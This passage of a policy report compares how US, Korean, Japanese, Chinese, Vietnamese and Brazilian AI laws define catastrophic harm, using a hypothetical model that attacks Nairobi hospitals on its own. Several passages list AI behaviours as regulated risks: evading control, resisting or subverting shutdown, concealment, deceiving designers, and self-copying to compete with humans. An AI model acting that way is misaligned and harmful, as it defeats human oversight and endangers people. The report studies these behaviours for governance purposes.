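Senate negotiators have taken a different approach. Their proposal would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks", according to Rozen's September 11 report for Reuters, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). The government could block certain models, and the federal courts would have a role. Rozen's follow-up, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), adds that companies would have to show they were taking reasonable precautions.

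The negotiators are John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on September 14 that the senators had not published any text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests.

In ordinary American negligence law, a company usually owes a duty of care to the people its conduct foreseeably endangers, whatever their nationality. A statute can set a different rule, and this bill will need a definition of catastrophic risk. If Congress borrowed the definition that the three states and the FRONTIER Act share, the bill would cover foreign deaths without any debate about them.

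Cruz has described the talks more narrowly. Stan reports a social media post in which Cruz said he was working with the other two on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the bill covered only those, it would exclude the hospital test case because of its cause, and it would exclude an identical attack in Los Angeles too. But a social media post is weak evidence of what a statute will contain, and Rozen's sources described the duty in general terms.

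Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks. On the same day, a House Democrat floated separate draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. The House draft would make the test whether a particular person may sue, rather than whether a disaster is big enough. A family in Nairobi that lost one person could in principle benefit, if the law let foreigners sue for deaths abroad.

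| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate duty-of-care draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Covered incident | Catastrophic risks |
| Casualties | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | At least 10 killed | No text published by September 14 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion in property | At least $100 million in economic damage | No text published by September 14 |
| Causes | Help with weapons, including cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | Unintended conduct; also resisting shutdown, concealment or loss of control, even without harm | Biological or nuclear threats, according to Cruz |
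| Harm tied to the United States? | No | No | Undecided in public |
| Overrides state frontier laws? | Yes | No | Yes, as reported |
| Hospital test case | Counts | Counts | Uncertain |
| Position | Before House committees in September; not law | Introduced July 23; not law | Under negotiation in September; not law |

### What would happen to the state definitions?

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names all three laws as targets.

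The bill's own text is less clear. California could argue that obligations already in force are not "new", so the bar applies only to later additions. But the bill bans enforcing state laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that the bar also covers existing obligations. A court might also consult the sponsors' summary, though Congress votes only on the bill.

If federal law did override the three state laws, the hospital test case would have the same result, because the federal definition doesn't mention place either. The developer would report to the federal government instead of to three state offices. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue over violations. Foreign governments are not listed as recipients, and California's law doesn't list them either.

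If the Nairobi attack happened in the first few months after the bill became law, the developer might not have to send a full incident report to any government office, state or federal, though it would already have to warn the police of an imminent danger. The bar on state laws has no start date, so it would apply immediately. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports, and large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks.

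The
 copy of the definition in California's whistleblower protections has a fair chance of surviving the FRONTIER Act. The bill bars state rules about disclosures "by a developer", and an employee who goes to the Attorney General is not the developer. The bill also has no whistleblower protection of its own, so California's would still provide protection that federal law did not.

A single federal definition would also be easier to narrow. At present, if New York limited its law to deaths in New York, California's law would still cover deaths in Nairobi. Once states could no longer regulate in this area, Congress could exclude deaths abroad nationwide by adding "in the United States" after "50 people" in the federal definition. The Under Secretary could not make that change alone, because the bill lets that official raise the computing and spending thresholds that determine which companies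 it covers, but not rewrite the harm definition.

The same risk applies to the Senate draft, which Stan reports would also override state AI laws. If it replaced the state definitions with a list of biological and nuclear threats, hospitals everywhere would lose the protection that state laws now offer against unsupervised cyberattacks. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave the state frontier laws in place. It would override only state open-records laws, by exempting the information that companies give to Homeland Security.

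Obernolte and Trahan's first attempt, a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, went further. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It also covered AI literacy, workforce training and international standards, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its "sweeping preemption" made the draft, as written, worse than no law.

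The July bill addressed part of that criticism. In a statement of support collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption" but asked for improvements. The preemption covers fewer subjects, since states could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children and enforce laws that apply to everyone. But the bar on state laws, previously limited to three years, now has no end date.

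### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. In the Senate, Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess and said in September that he might hold one later.

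The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress with the same or different definitions.

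## What do the laws of South Korea, Japan, China and other countries count?

None of these countries uses the American thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. South Korea's law is meant to prevent harm to human life, physical safety and fundamental rights, and the sixty deaths in Nairobi probably count under it. Japan's law doesn't define severe harm. China's binding rules mostly protect the nation and people in China, while its nonbinding guidance also covers dangers to humanity.

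### South Korea's duties for the most powerful models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Officials called its safety duties for frontier AI a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The EU and California already had such duties in force, so South Korea was first only among countries.

Article 32 requires developers of the most powerful AI to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A presidential decree sets out which AI this covers. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) and other summaries list three conditions, and a system has to meet all of them:

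- Its training used at least 10^26 operations.
- It uses cutting-edge AI technology.
- It is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

The computing threshold is about the same as in the American state laws and ten times the EU's, as IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* points out. No Korean model had reached the threshold as of spring 2026, so in practice these duties could apply only to foreign companies.

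### No number of deaths, and an industry request for one

Neither the Act nor the decree sets a number of deaths or an amount of damage. Apart from the computing threshold, the main figures determine which foreign companies need a representative in Korea. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists them as about $662 million in total annual revenue, $6.6 million in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea. These figures measure a company's size and its Korean business rather than how many people it might harm.

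In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a binding notice to implement Article 32. The draft defined risk as the likelihood and potential severity of harm to human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. It defined a safety incident as a case where an AI failure or similar cause made such a risk real or seriously harmed public safety. A company would have to report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it, its first response within seven days, and the outcome within 15 days.

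According to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the ministry's guidelines already include the same deadlines. The guidelines' examples of incidents include loss of control and the accidental exposure of personal information, so an incident can be much smaller than a catastrophe under California's law. But Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that guidelines are the lowest level of the Korean rules and don't bind companies.

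The strongest objection to the draft came from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. In its comments, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), BSA asks the ministry to define incidents by death, serious injury or major property damage. It argues that vague definitions will lead companies to report trivial errors, which could make serious cases harder to spot. Vague definitions might also discourage companies from looking for risks, since every risk they identify could later become a reportable incident.

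These concerns are reasonable, but a fixed damage threshold is biased against poor countries, and a definition without numbers avoids that bias. BSA's proposal also doesn't limit where the harm must occur, and it cites the California and EU definitions as examples.

### "Human life" and the Korean people

The decree and the draft notice refer to the lives of *saram*, the ordinary Korean word for people. The Act's purpose, as set out in its opening article, is to protect the rights and dignity of the *gungmin*, a narrower word that means the people of a nation and usually refers to its citizens.

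English readers can easily miss the difference. The translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has "human rights and dignity" in the purpose clause. A summary on the Vietnamese legal site phapluatphattrien.vn refers to the rights and dignity of citizens, which is closer to the original. The Act's definition of AI ethics also refers to citizens' rights, lives and property, according to a summary by NYCU, a university in Taiwan.

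The stronger reading is that the rules on dangerous models also cover harm to foreigners, because they use the wider word *saram* ("person"). A company could argue that the whole law is about harm to Koreans, because its purpose clause refers to the *gungmin* ("nationals"). But Korean statutes often begin that way, so the clause is weak evidence that the drafters wanted to exclude foreign deaths. *Saram* is also standard wording, so it doesn't prove that they were thinking of people abroad.

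"Fundamental rights" is a more limited term. South Korea's constitution grants most of these rights to "all citizens", though its Constitutional Court has extended those based on human dignity to foreigners. If a model leaked the medical records of Kenyan patients, a company could dispute whether Korean constitutional rights were at stake. Their deaths would not raise this problem, because the rules list human life separately.

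### Whom do the rules on high-impact AI protect?

The Act has separate duties for "high-impact" AI. In CSET's translation, the Act defines this as AI that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed area, such as energy, drinking water, health care, hiring or loans. A company first checks whether its system is used in a listed area, then how serious the effects could be. Eichen explains that a system often falls outside the category if a person with real authority reviews its output and makes the final decision.

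Several of the areas have an implied territorial limit. The Act defines health care services, for example, by reference to South Korea's own framework law on health, so the area clearly includes a diagnostic system in a Seoul hospital but probably not the same system in a Nairobi hospital. The wording on human life doesn't bring the Nairobi system under the Act, because a system has to meet that test and also fall within one of the areas.

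Being in South Korea doesn't guarantee protection under its AI law. Most of the duties for high-impact AI protect "users", and the ministry's guidelines treat a hospital that buys a diagnostic system as the user, while the patient is only an "affected person". The main provision for affected persons requires companies to make an effort to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, but they can't be fined for skipping the assessment.

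Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that some frontier models could face both sets of duties. Article 32 is more useful to people abroad because it covers a powerful model's risks without limiting them to listed areas or to users.

### Acts abroad, and the hospital test case

Article 4 also applies the Act to conduct outside South Korea that affects the domestic market or users. The clause defines the Act's scope, but its wording might affect whose harm counts.

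Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes the law as covering foreign AI *systems* that affect Korean users or markets. On that reading, the law covers the whole of a model that has Korean customers, including any danger the model poses in Kenya. NYCU and FPF's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* refers instead to *activities* that have such effects. That wording is closer to the Korean text, which uses the word for "acts".

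Suppose the developer in the hospital test case also sells its model in South Korea. The company could argue that the Act doesn't cover the attack, because it was an act in Kenya that had no effect on Korean users or the Korean market.

The argument is weaker than it looks because Article 32 regulates what the developer does, and the attack is something the developer should have tried to prevent. Offering the model to Korean customers affects the Korean market, which should be enough for the Act's safety duties to apply to the developer. The attack would then count because it killed people.

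The sixty deaths therefore probably count. Even a single death could count if the final notice kept the draft's definition of an incident. The developer would have to tell the ministry within 24 hours, even though nobody in South Korea was hurt. It should also have assessed the danger beforehand, since the same capability threatens hospitals in Busan. The Act would not apply if the developer had no Korean customers and no other effect on the Korean market.

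The penalties are small. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only exceptional cases. Shin & Kim's examples of such cases are serious social issues such as loss of life or human rights violations. Sixty deaths would seem to qualify, but the ministry could decide that a disaster in Kenya was not a serious issue for Korean society.

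### Korean proposals with a national focus

Some proposed amendments would tie the law more closely to South Korea's own security. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the Act between June 22 and August 3. One, from the opposition lawmaker Kim Sung-won, would let the government designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. His office said it was meant to protect the country's critical infrastructure and the *gungmin*. A model that mainly threatened foreign hospitals would be harder to designate under this test than to regulate under Article 32.

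The Act excludes AI used only for defense or national security. On November 6 the national AI strategy committee approved a plan to cover such AI through separate legislation, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). For other subjects, the committee prefers amending existing laws to writing new ones. *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* (박, 2026) reports that lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months. Most changes to whose harm counts are therefore likely to come as amendments to the AI Basic Act or other existing laws.

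*대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (관계부처 합동, 2026), a set of shared ethical principles that several ministries issued jointly in August, contains South Korea's broadest statement about whom AI could harm. It separates AI's challenges for individuals, society and humanity. Under humanity, it lists the burden on resources and the environment and effects on future generations, but does not mention mass deaths. The principles are not enforceable duties.

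### Japan does not define severe harm

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, has no category like catastrophic or systemic risk, no computing threshold and no penalties. It mainly directs the government to promote AI and plan for its use. Companies have a general duty to cooperate with government policy.

The Act comes closest to describing harm in its basic principles, which warn that improper use of AI could encourage crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other harm to the peace of people's lives or to their rights and interests. The Act's word for "people" is *kokumin*, written with the same Chinese characters as the Korean *gungmin*. Its list of harms is much milder than the American ones, since it includes copyright infringement alongside crime and never mentions mass casualties.

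Article 16 directs the government to analyze cases where misuse of AI has violated the rights of the *kokumin* and to consider countermeasures. The government can then give companies guidance and advice. The Nairobi attack would not be such a case, because no one in Japan was hurt. But the article also directs the government to gather information on AI developments at home and abroad, so officials could still study the attack and warn Japanese hospitals. The Act would not require the developer to report the attack.

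### China's binding rules

China has no comprehensive AI law. Its main binding rules on generative AI are the 2023 interim measures, which apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. The measures prohibit content that endangers national security or social stability, among other things. They also require companies to respect other people's rights and not endanger their physical or mental health, but don't specify where those people live.

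The scope clause removes much of the benefit for people abroad. The measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company in Shenzhen that sold a model only to Kenyan hospitals would therefore have no duties under them, although other Chinese laws might apply. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act in the US Congress would cover American developers whose only customers are foreign.

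Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026. They commit the state to monitoring AI risks and strengthening safety supervision, and they make it easier to pursue foreign organizations whose activities endanger China's cybersecurity. The provision on foreign organizations would cover a cyberattack from Nairobi on hospitals in Shanghai. It would not cover an attack launched from China against hospitals in another country, though ordinary Chinese criminal law could.

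### Humanity in China's guidance

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers a much wider range of harms. A national committee on cybersecurity standards and the national computer emergency response center published it in September 2025. It is guidance, so a company doesn't break the law by ignoring it.

One of the framework's principles is to prevent loss of control that could threaten human survival and development. It describes AI that might suddenly become far more capable than expected, acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. It also warns that AI could give extremists and terrorists knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and calls the result a threat to world peace and security.

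The same document also covers dangers to China's national security and social order, so it counts harms to both the nation and humanity. It has no casualty threshold and proposes grading risks by where people use an AI system, how capable the system is and how widely they use it. An unsupervised attack on hospitals in Nairobi fits the loss-of-control risks it covers, but the framework doesn't legally require the developer to report the attack.

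Future legislation could make some of this binding. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards would affect when a developer has to look for risks, from training to retirement, but they wouldn't determine whose harm counts.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 gives some idea of how Chinese lawmakers might handle conduct abroad. It covers data processing outside China that harms China's national security, the public interest, or the rights of Chinese citizens and organizations. An AI law with the same rule would cover a Californian model that harmed patients in Shanghai, but not one that harmed only patients in Nairobi. The Data Security Law is only a rough guide, though, because the framework's language about human survival could still influence the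 safety standards.

### Vietnam and Brazil

Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026. It treats a system as high-risk if it could significantly damage life, health, the lawful rights of organizations and individuals, national or public interests, or national security. The other harms on the list don't have to affect the nation's interests, so a death abroad could count as damage to life. The law covers foreign companies only if they take part in AI activities in Vietnam. This condition probably excludes more cases than the description of harm does.

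Brazil's Senate approved AI Bill 2338 in December 2024. The bill borrows the EU's term "systemic risk" but defines it by a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights, with no reference to a market. This avoids the EU definition's problem of deciding whether sixty deaths affect trade. A company could still argue that "fundamental rights" means rights under Brazil's constitution, and that patients in Nairobi do not have them.

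### Numbers, protected interests and national security

| Instrument | Legal force | Deaths or damage required | Whose harm the wording covers | Hospital test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Binding; notice defining incidents still a draft in August 2026 | No figure | People's lives, safety and fundamental rights | Probably counts |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Binding, without penalties | No figure | Rights and interests of the *kokumin* | No category of severe harm to apply |
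| China's 2023 interim measures | Binding | No figure | National security, social stability and other people's health | Outside the scope clause, unless the developer serves the public in mainland China |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Guidance | No figure | Humanity and the nation | Fits the description, but creates no duty |
| Vietnam's AI law | Binding | No figure | Life, health, lawful rights and national interests | Could count if the developer is active in Vietnam |
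| Brazil's Bill 2338, Senate text | Bill | No figure | Individual and social fundamental rights | Uncertain |

A casualty threshold makes it harder for a regulator to ignore deaths abroad than a list of protected interests does. If a law's threshold is "more than 50 people" and 60 have died abroad, an official who wants to exclude them has to find a territorial limit elsewhere in the text. Under a list, the official can decide that the impact was not "significant". But a list can cover more foreign harm than a threshold. An attack that killed three patients in Nairobi would be far below California's threshold, but could be a reportable incident under South Korea's draft notice.

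When a law refers to national security, whether a harm counts depends on its effect on the state. A model that leaked Chinese military plans would clearly harm Chinese national security, even if no one was injured. If a model caused a power failure that killed sixty people in Mongolia, the harm would count only if it also affected China, for example by cutting off a military base or sending refugees across the border.

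## What changes when the danger is defined as a threat to national security?

Defining the danger as a threat to national security changes the tests less than it changes what governments do with the results. Government testers in the United States and Britain look for models that can break into computer networks or help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, and such a model is as dangerous in Nairobi as in London. But the testers' instructions concern the security of their own country or its allies, so they may not test for dangers that only other countries face. In 2026 the US government also cited its own security as a reason to keep new models away from foreign testers.

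A cabinet member set out each testing body's remit in a public announcement. Courts are unlikely to read that wording as closely as they might read "more than 50 people" in California's law. The wording matters mainly as a guide to how staff should spend their time.

### What the two testing bodies look for

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it a new remit. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI leads unclassified tests of capabilities "that may pose risks to national security", and developers take part voluntarily. It focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical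 weapons". These examples do not include loss of control over a model, which the state laws list as a separate cause of catastrophe.

CAISI also assesses AI systems from adversary countries for hidden back doors and "malign foreign influence". Its job includes representing US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. If Kenya responded to an attack on its hospitals by proposing strict licensing for American models, CAISI could argue against the proposal.

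Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the dangers the institute studies: the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute does not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team studies crimes that "threaten to harm British citizens", but Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised to protect "our citizens – and those of our allies".

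CAISI's remit includes no commitment to protect the citizens of allies. Kyle did not specify which countries he meant by allies. Kenya has a fair claim to be one, since British soldiers have trained there for decades and the United States named it a major non-NATO ally in 2024. Many other poor countries would have a weaker claim.

Ten days later, Kyle said in a statement to Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from" and share its research with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He also warned that dangers might come from people misusing the models or from the models themselves. The latter describes the hospital test case, in which no human directs the attack.

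People disagree about how much the new names changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presents CAISI as continuing the old institute's core mission, with support from both parties. Carvao (2025) sees a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competition. In Britain, Kyle said the institute's work would not change. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that the British institute's partnership with a defence laboratory turned the government's attention to military and security uses.

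Both bodies kept working on weapons and hacking, so hospital patients at risk from a cyberattack probably lost little protection. People at risk from a biased model, whether in Britain or abroad, lost more because the British institute stopped working on bias altogether.

### A bill that would make testing compulsory

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, would run the tests. Developers would have to hand over whatever the department requested, including a model's weights, and could not release a model without taking part, though they would not have to pass the tests. The penalty for refusing would be at least $1 million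 a day.

The department would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill defines this with a list and no casualty threshold:

- **Loss of control:** the system disobeys its instructions, exceeds its intended scope or subverts shutdown, for example.
- **Weaponization:** a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organization or another adversary of the US government might turn the system into a weapon.
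- **Infrastructure:** the system threatens the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure.
- **Social harm:** it significantly erodes civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets.
- **Scheming:** it deceives its designers or operators.

An attempt at any of these also counts. The infrastructure item covers only systems vital to the United States, as does the AI Kill Switch Act's reference to critical infrastructure.

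The weaponization item depends on the attacker's identity instead of the victim's. The danger that Russia's military might use a model against hospitals in Nairobi would count, because Russia is on the government's list of foreign adversaries. If a criminal gang with no hostility to the United States threatened identical harm to the same patients, that danger probably would not count under this item.

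The hospital test case would probably qualify as loss of control, because the model acts beyond what its developer intended, and that item applies wherever the patients are. The bill's stated purpose is to help Congress "safeguard American citizens", but the department would also have to assess whether AI could pose "existential threats to humanity". The bill has no category for a disaster confined to one foreign country, which would count only if it fitted an item on the list.

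The department would give its findings to the developer and send Congress recommendations on how to oversee advanced AI. The bill doesn't require the department to warn a foreign government about a danger it finds. Like the House bills, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends unless it becomes law first.

### The White House framework

The most important American testing arrangement is an unpublished one. It comes from Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. The order speaks of confronting "any and all threats to our country" and leading an "America First cybersecurity effort". It directed several departments to do two things within 60 days:

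- Develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying and code-breaking agency, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
- Design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The government would also help choose the partners.

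The order defines danger much more narrowly than CAISI does. Its definition depends on skill at hacking, so it would not cover a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at breaking into computers. CAISI could still test such a model under its own voluntary agreements.

In August the White House completed the framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of advanced American models and reports that it was finished weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. The framework was to exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

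The public still could not read the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records through a freedom-of-information request, but they revealed very little, according to AI critic Gary Marcus in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The order behind the framework does not mention harm abroad, and the framework's text is hidden, so nobody outside the process can check whether it does.

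The order rules out a mandatory licence, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because the government had just shown what it could do to a company. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing it broadly. If this is licensing, it has no published definition of harm. An official could block a model's release because of sixty expected deaths abroad, or allow it despite them, without having to explain how those deaths counted.

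In October Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). It adopted a charter within two weeks, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The FTC chairman's appointment brings in a different idea of whom to protect, because a 2006 law lets the FTC act against unfair or deceptive practices that harm people abroad if important parts of the conduct took place in the United States, and seek compensation for foreign victims.

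### One test that protects Kenyans, and one that does not

Suppose CAISI finds, before a model's release, that the model can break into patient-monitor software used by hospitals in Ohio and Nairobi. CAISI tells the developer, which trains the model to refuse requests to do so. This safeguard applies to users everywhere.

The software flaw also needs fixing. Trump's order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to check such flaws and distribute patches. The software's maker would normally send the same patch to all its customers, so the hospital in Nairobi would become safer too, although nobody involved was thinking about Kenya. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, notes that skill at finding flaws can help hospitals close holes in their systems or help an attacker shut the hospitals down.

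Suppose a weaker model can't get into an up-to-date American hospital, but can easily get into a hospital that hasn't replaced its software in ten years. Poorer hospitals are more likely to have software that old. If the NSA director judges models by the defences of American systems, this one will not be a covered frontier model, and the government will not test it under the framework. If it is also cheap and open, the exemption could exclude it anyway. It could then kill sixty patients in Nairobi without ever reaching the level that worries American officials.

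The order gives some reason to hope for a lower threshold because it mentions "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", some of which also run old software. If the director sets the threshold with them in mind, Kenyan hospitals could benefit too, depending on how closely their weaknesses resemble those of rural American hospitals.

Language can also separate national from foreign dangers. A model that refuses to write malicious software in English but writes it in Swahili threatens everyone, because an attacker in any country can translate a request into Swahili. A model that gives dangerous medical advice only in Swahili mostly endangers people in East Africa. A tester focused on national security has good reason to look for the first weakness but little reason to look for the second.

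Testers could also find a flaw and keep it secret. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them for spying and cyber operations. Keeping a flaw secret harms the country much less if only foreign hospitals use the program than if American hospitals do. There is no public evidence that the new testing system has led to a decision to keep a flaw secret, but giving a spy agency a central role makes the conflict of interest harder to dismiss.

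### Why a security body may still be the best tester

The best argument for the national security approach is that it makes good tests possible. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a biological weapon, a tester has to know which steps people usually fail at. Governments keep much of that knowledge secret. Unlike most university laboratories and health ministries, CAISI can work with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies, and the British institute can work with the National Cyber Security Centre.

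Defining the danger as a threat to national security also attracts money. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg has called the British institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. A well-funded body that aims to protect only London might protect more people in Nairobi than one that has a duty to protect everyone but little money or access to models.

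In late 2024 the two institutes also jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their findings. That November the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, with founding members including Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. In 2025 members ran joint tests in several languages, including Swahili, and one exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. These tests are better evidence of concern for people abroad than the word "allies" in a speech. They also show the value of membership, because institutes concerned only with English-speaking users would probably not have chosen Swahili. The members later renamed the network to emphasize measurement and evaluation.

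Even tests that treat foreign models as threats can help foreigners. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models it tested to follow malicious instructions. A hospital in Nairobi choosing an AI system can use that warning as easily as one in Ohio. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, which is a reasonable concern for the US government but does little to help the hospital judge its patients' safety.

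Secrecy limits these benefits. Lutnick put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations, which it can publish, but the White House framework relies on a classified test. The more a test relies on secret knowledge, the harder it may be to share its details with countries outside a small circle of allies.

### Who gets to test a model first?

The events of 2026 are the strongest evidence against relying on allies to share AI models. The June 12 export order barred every foreign national from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it cut off everyone. The University of Surrey, in announcing a paper that calls for access guarantees between governments, notes that users in allied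 countries lost access without warning.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban covered cyber defenders from partner countries, and that the EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. The government lifted the controls within three weeks. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warned that the order might be only the beginning of treating AI development as a security matter.

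Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1. It had not given the British institute access for testing before the release, though it had given access to similar American bodies, according to Financial Times reporting cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, Stan reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and gave another reason: "Because they're American companies".

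The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that the EU's cybersecurity agency also struggled to get access. The agency began testing Mythos 5 only after months of talks and still had no access to Mythos 5.1. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British AI strategy that relied on the UK's testing institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

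Testing a model in the United States first, with a 30-day delay for other countries, may do those countries little harm if the developer keeps the model from the public until their defenders have also had time to prepare. The danger is greater if the developer releases the model as soon as American systems are ready, or if criminals steal it in the meantime. Hospitals in Nairobi would then face attackers using a model that their own government's experts had never seen.

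Chatham House also disputes that such restrictions serve American security. A cyberattack on foreign banks could spread through the financial system to the United States, and American officials would be less prepared for it if foreign institutes had been unable to study the model. An attack confined to a few Kenyan hospitals would not pose that risk.

In October the Trump administration reversed its request about the British institute, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Two days before that report, the new task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But on October 13, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) still listed as an open question whether the unpublished framework prevents companies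 from sharing models with foreign governments. American developers can again give Britain the early access it briefly lost, but Washington has not publicly guaranteed that it will allow this for the next model, and Kenya has never had such access.

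## Do harms caused by a government's own use of AI count?

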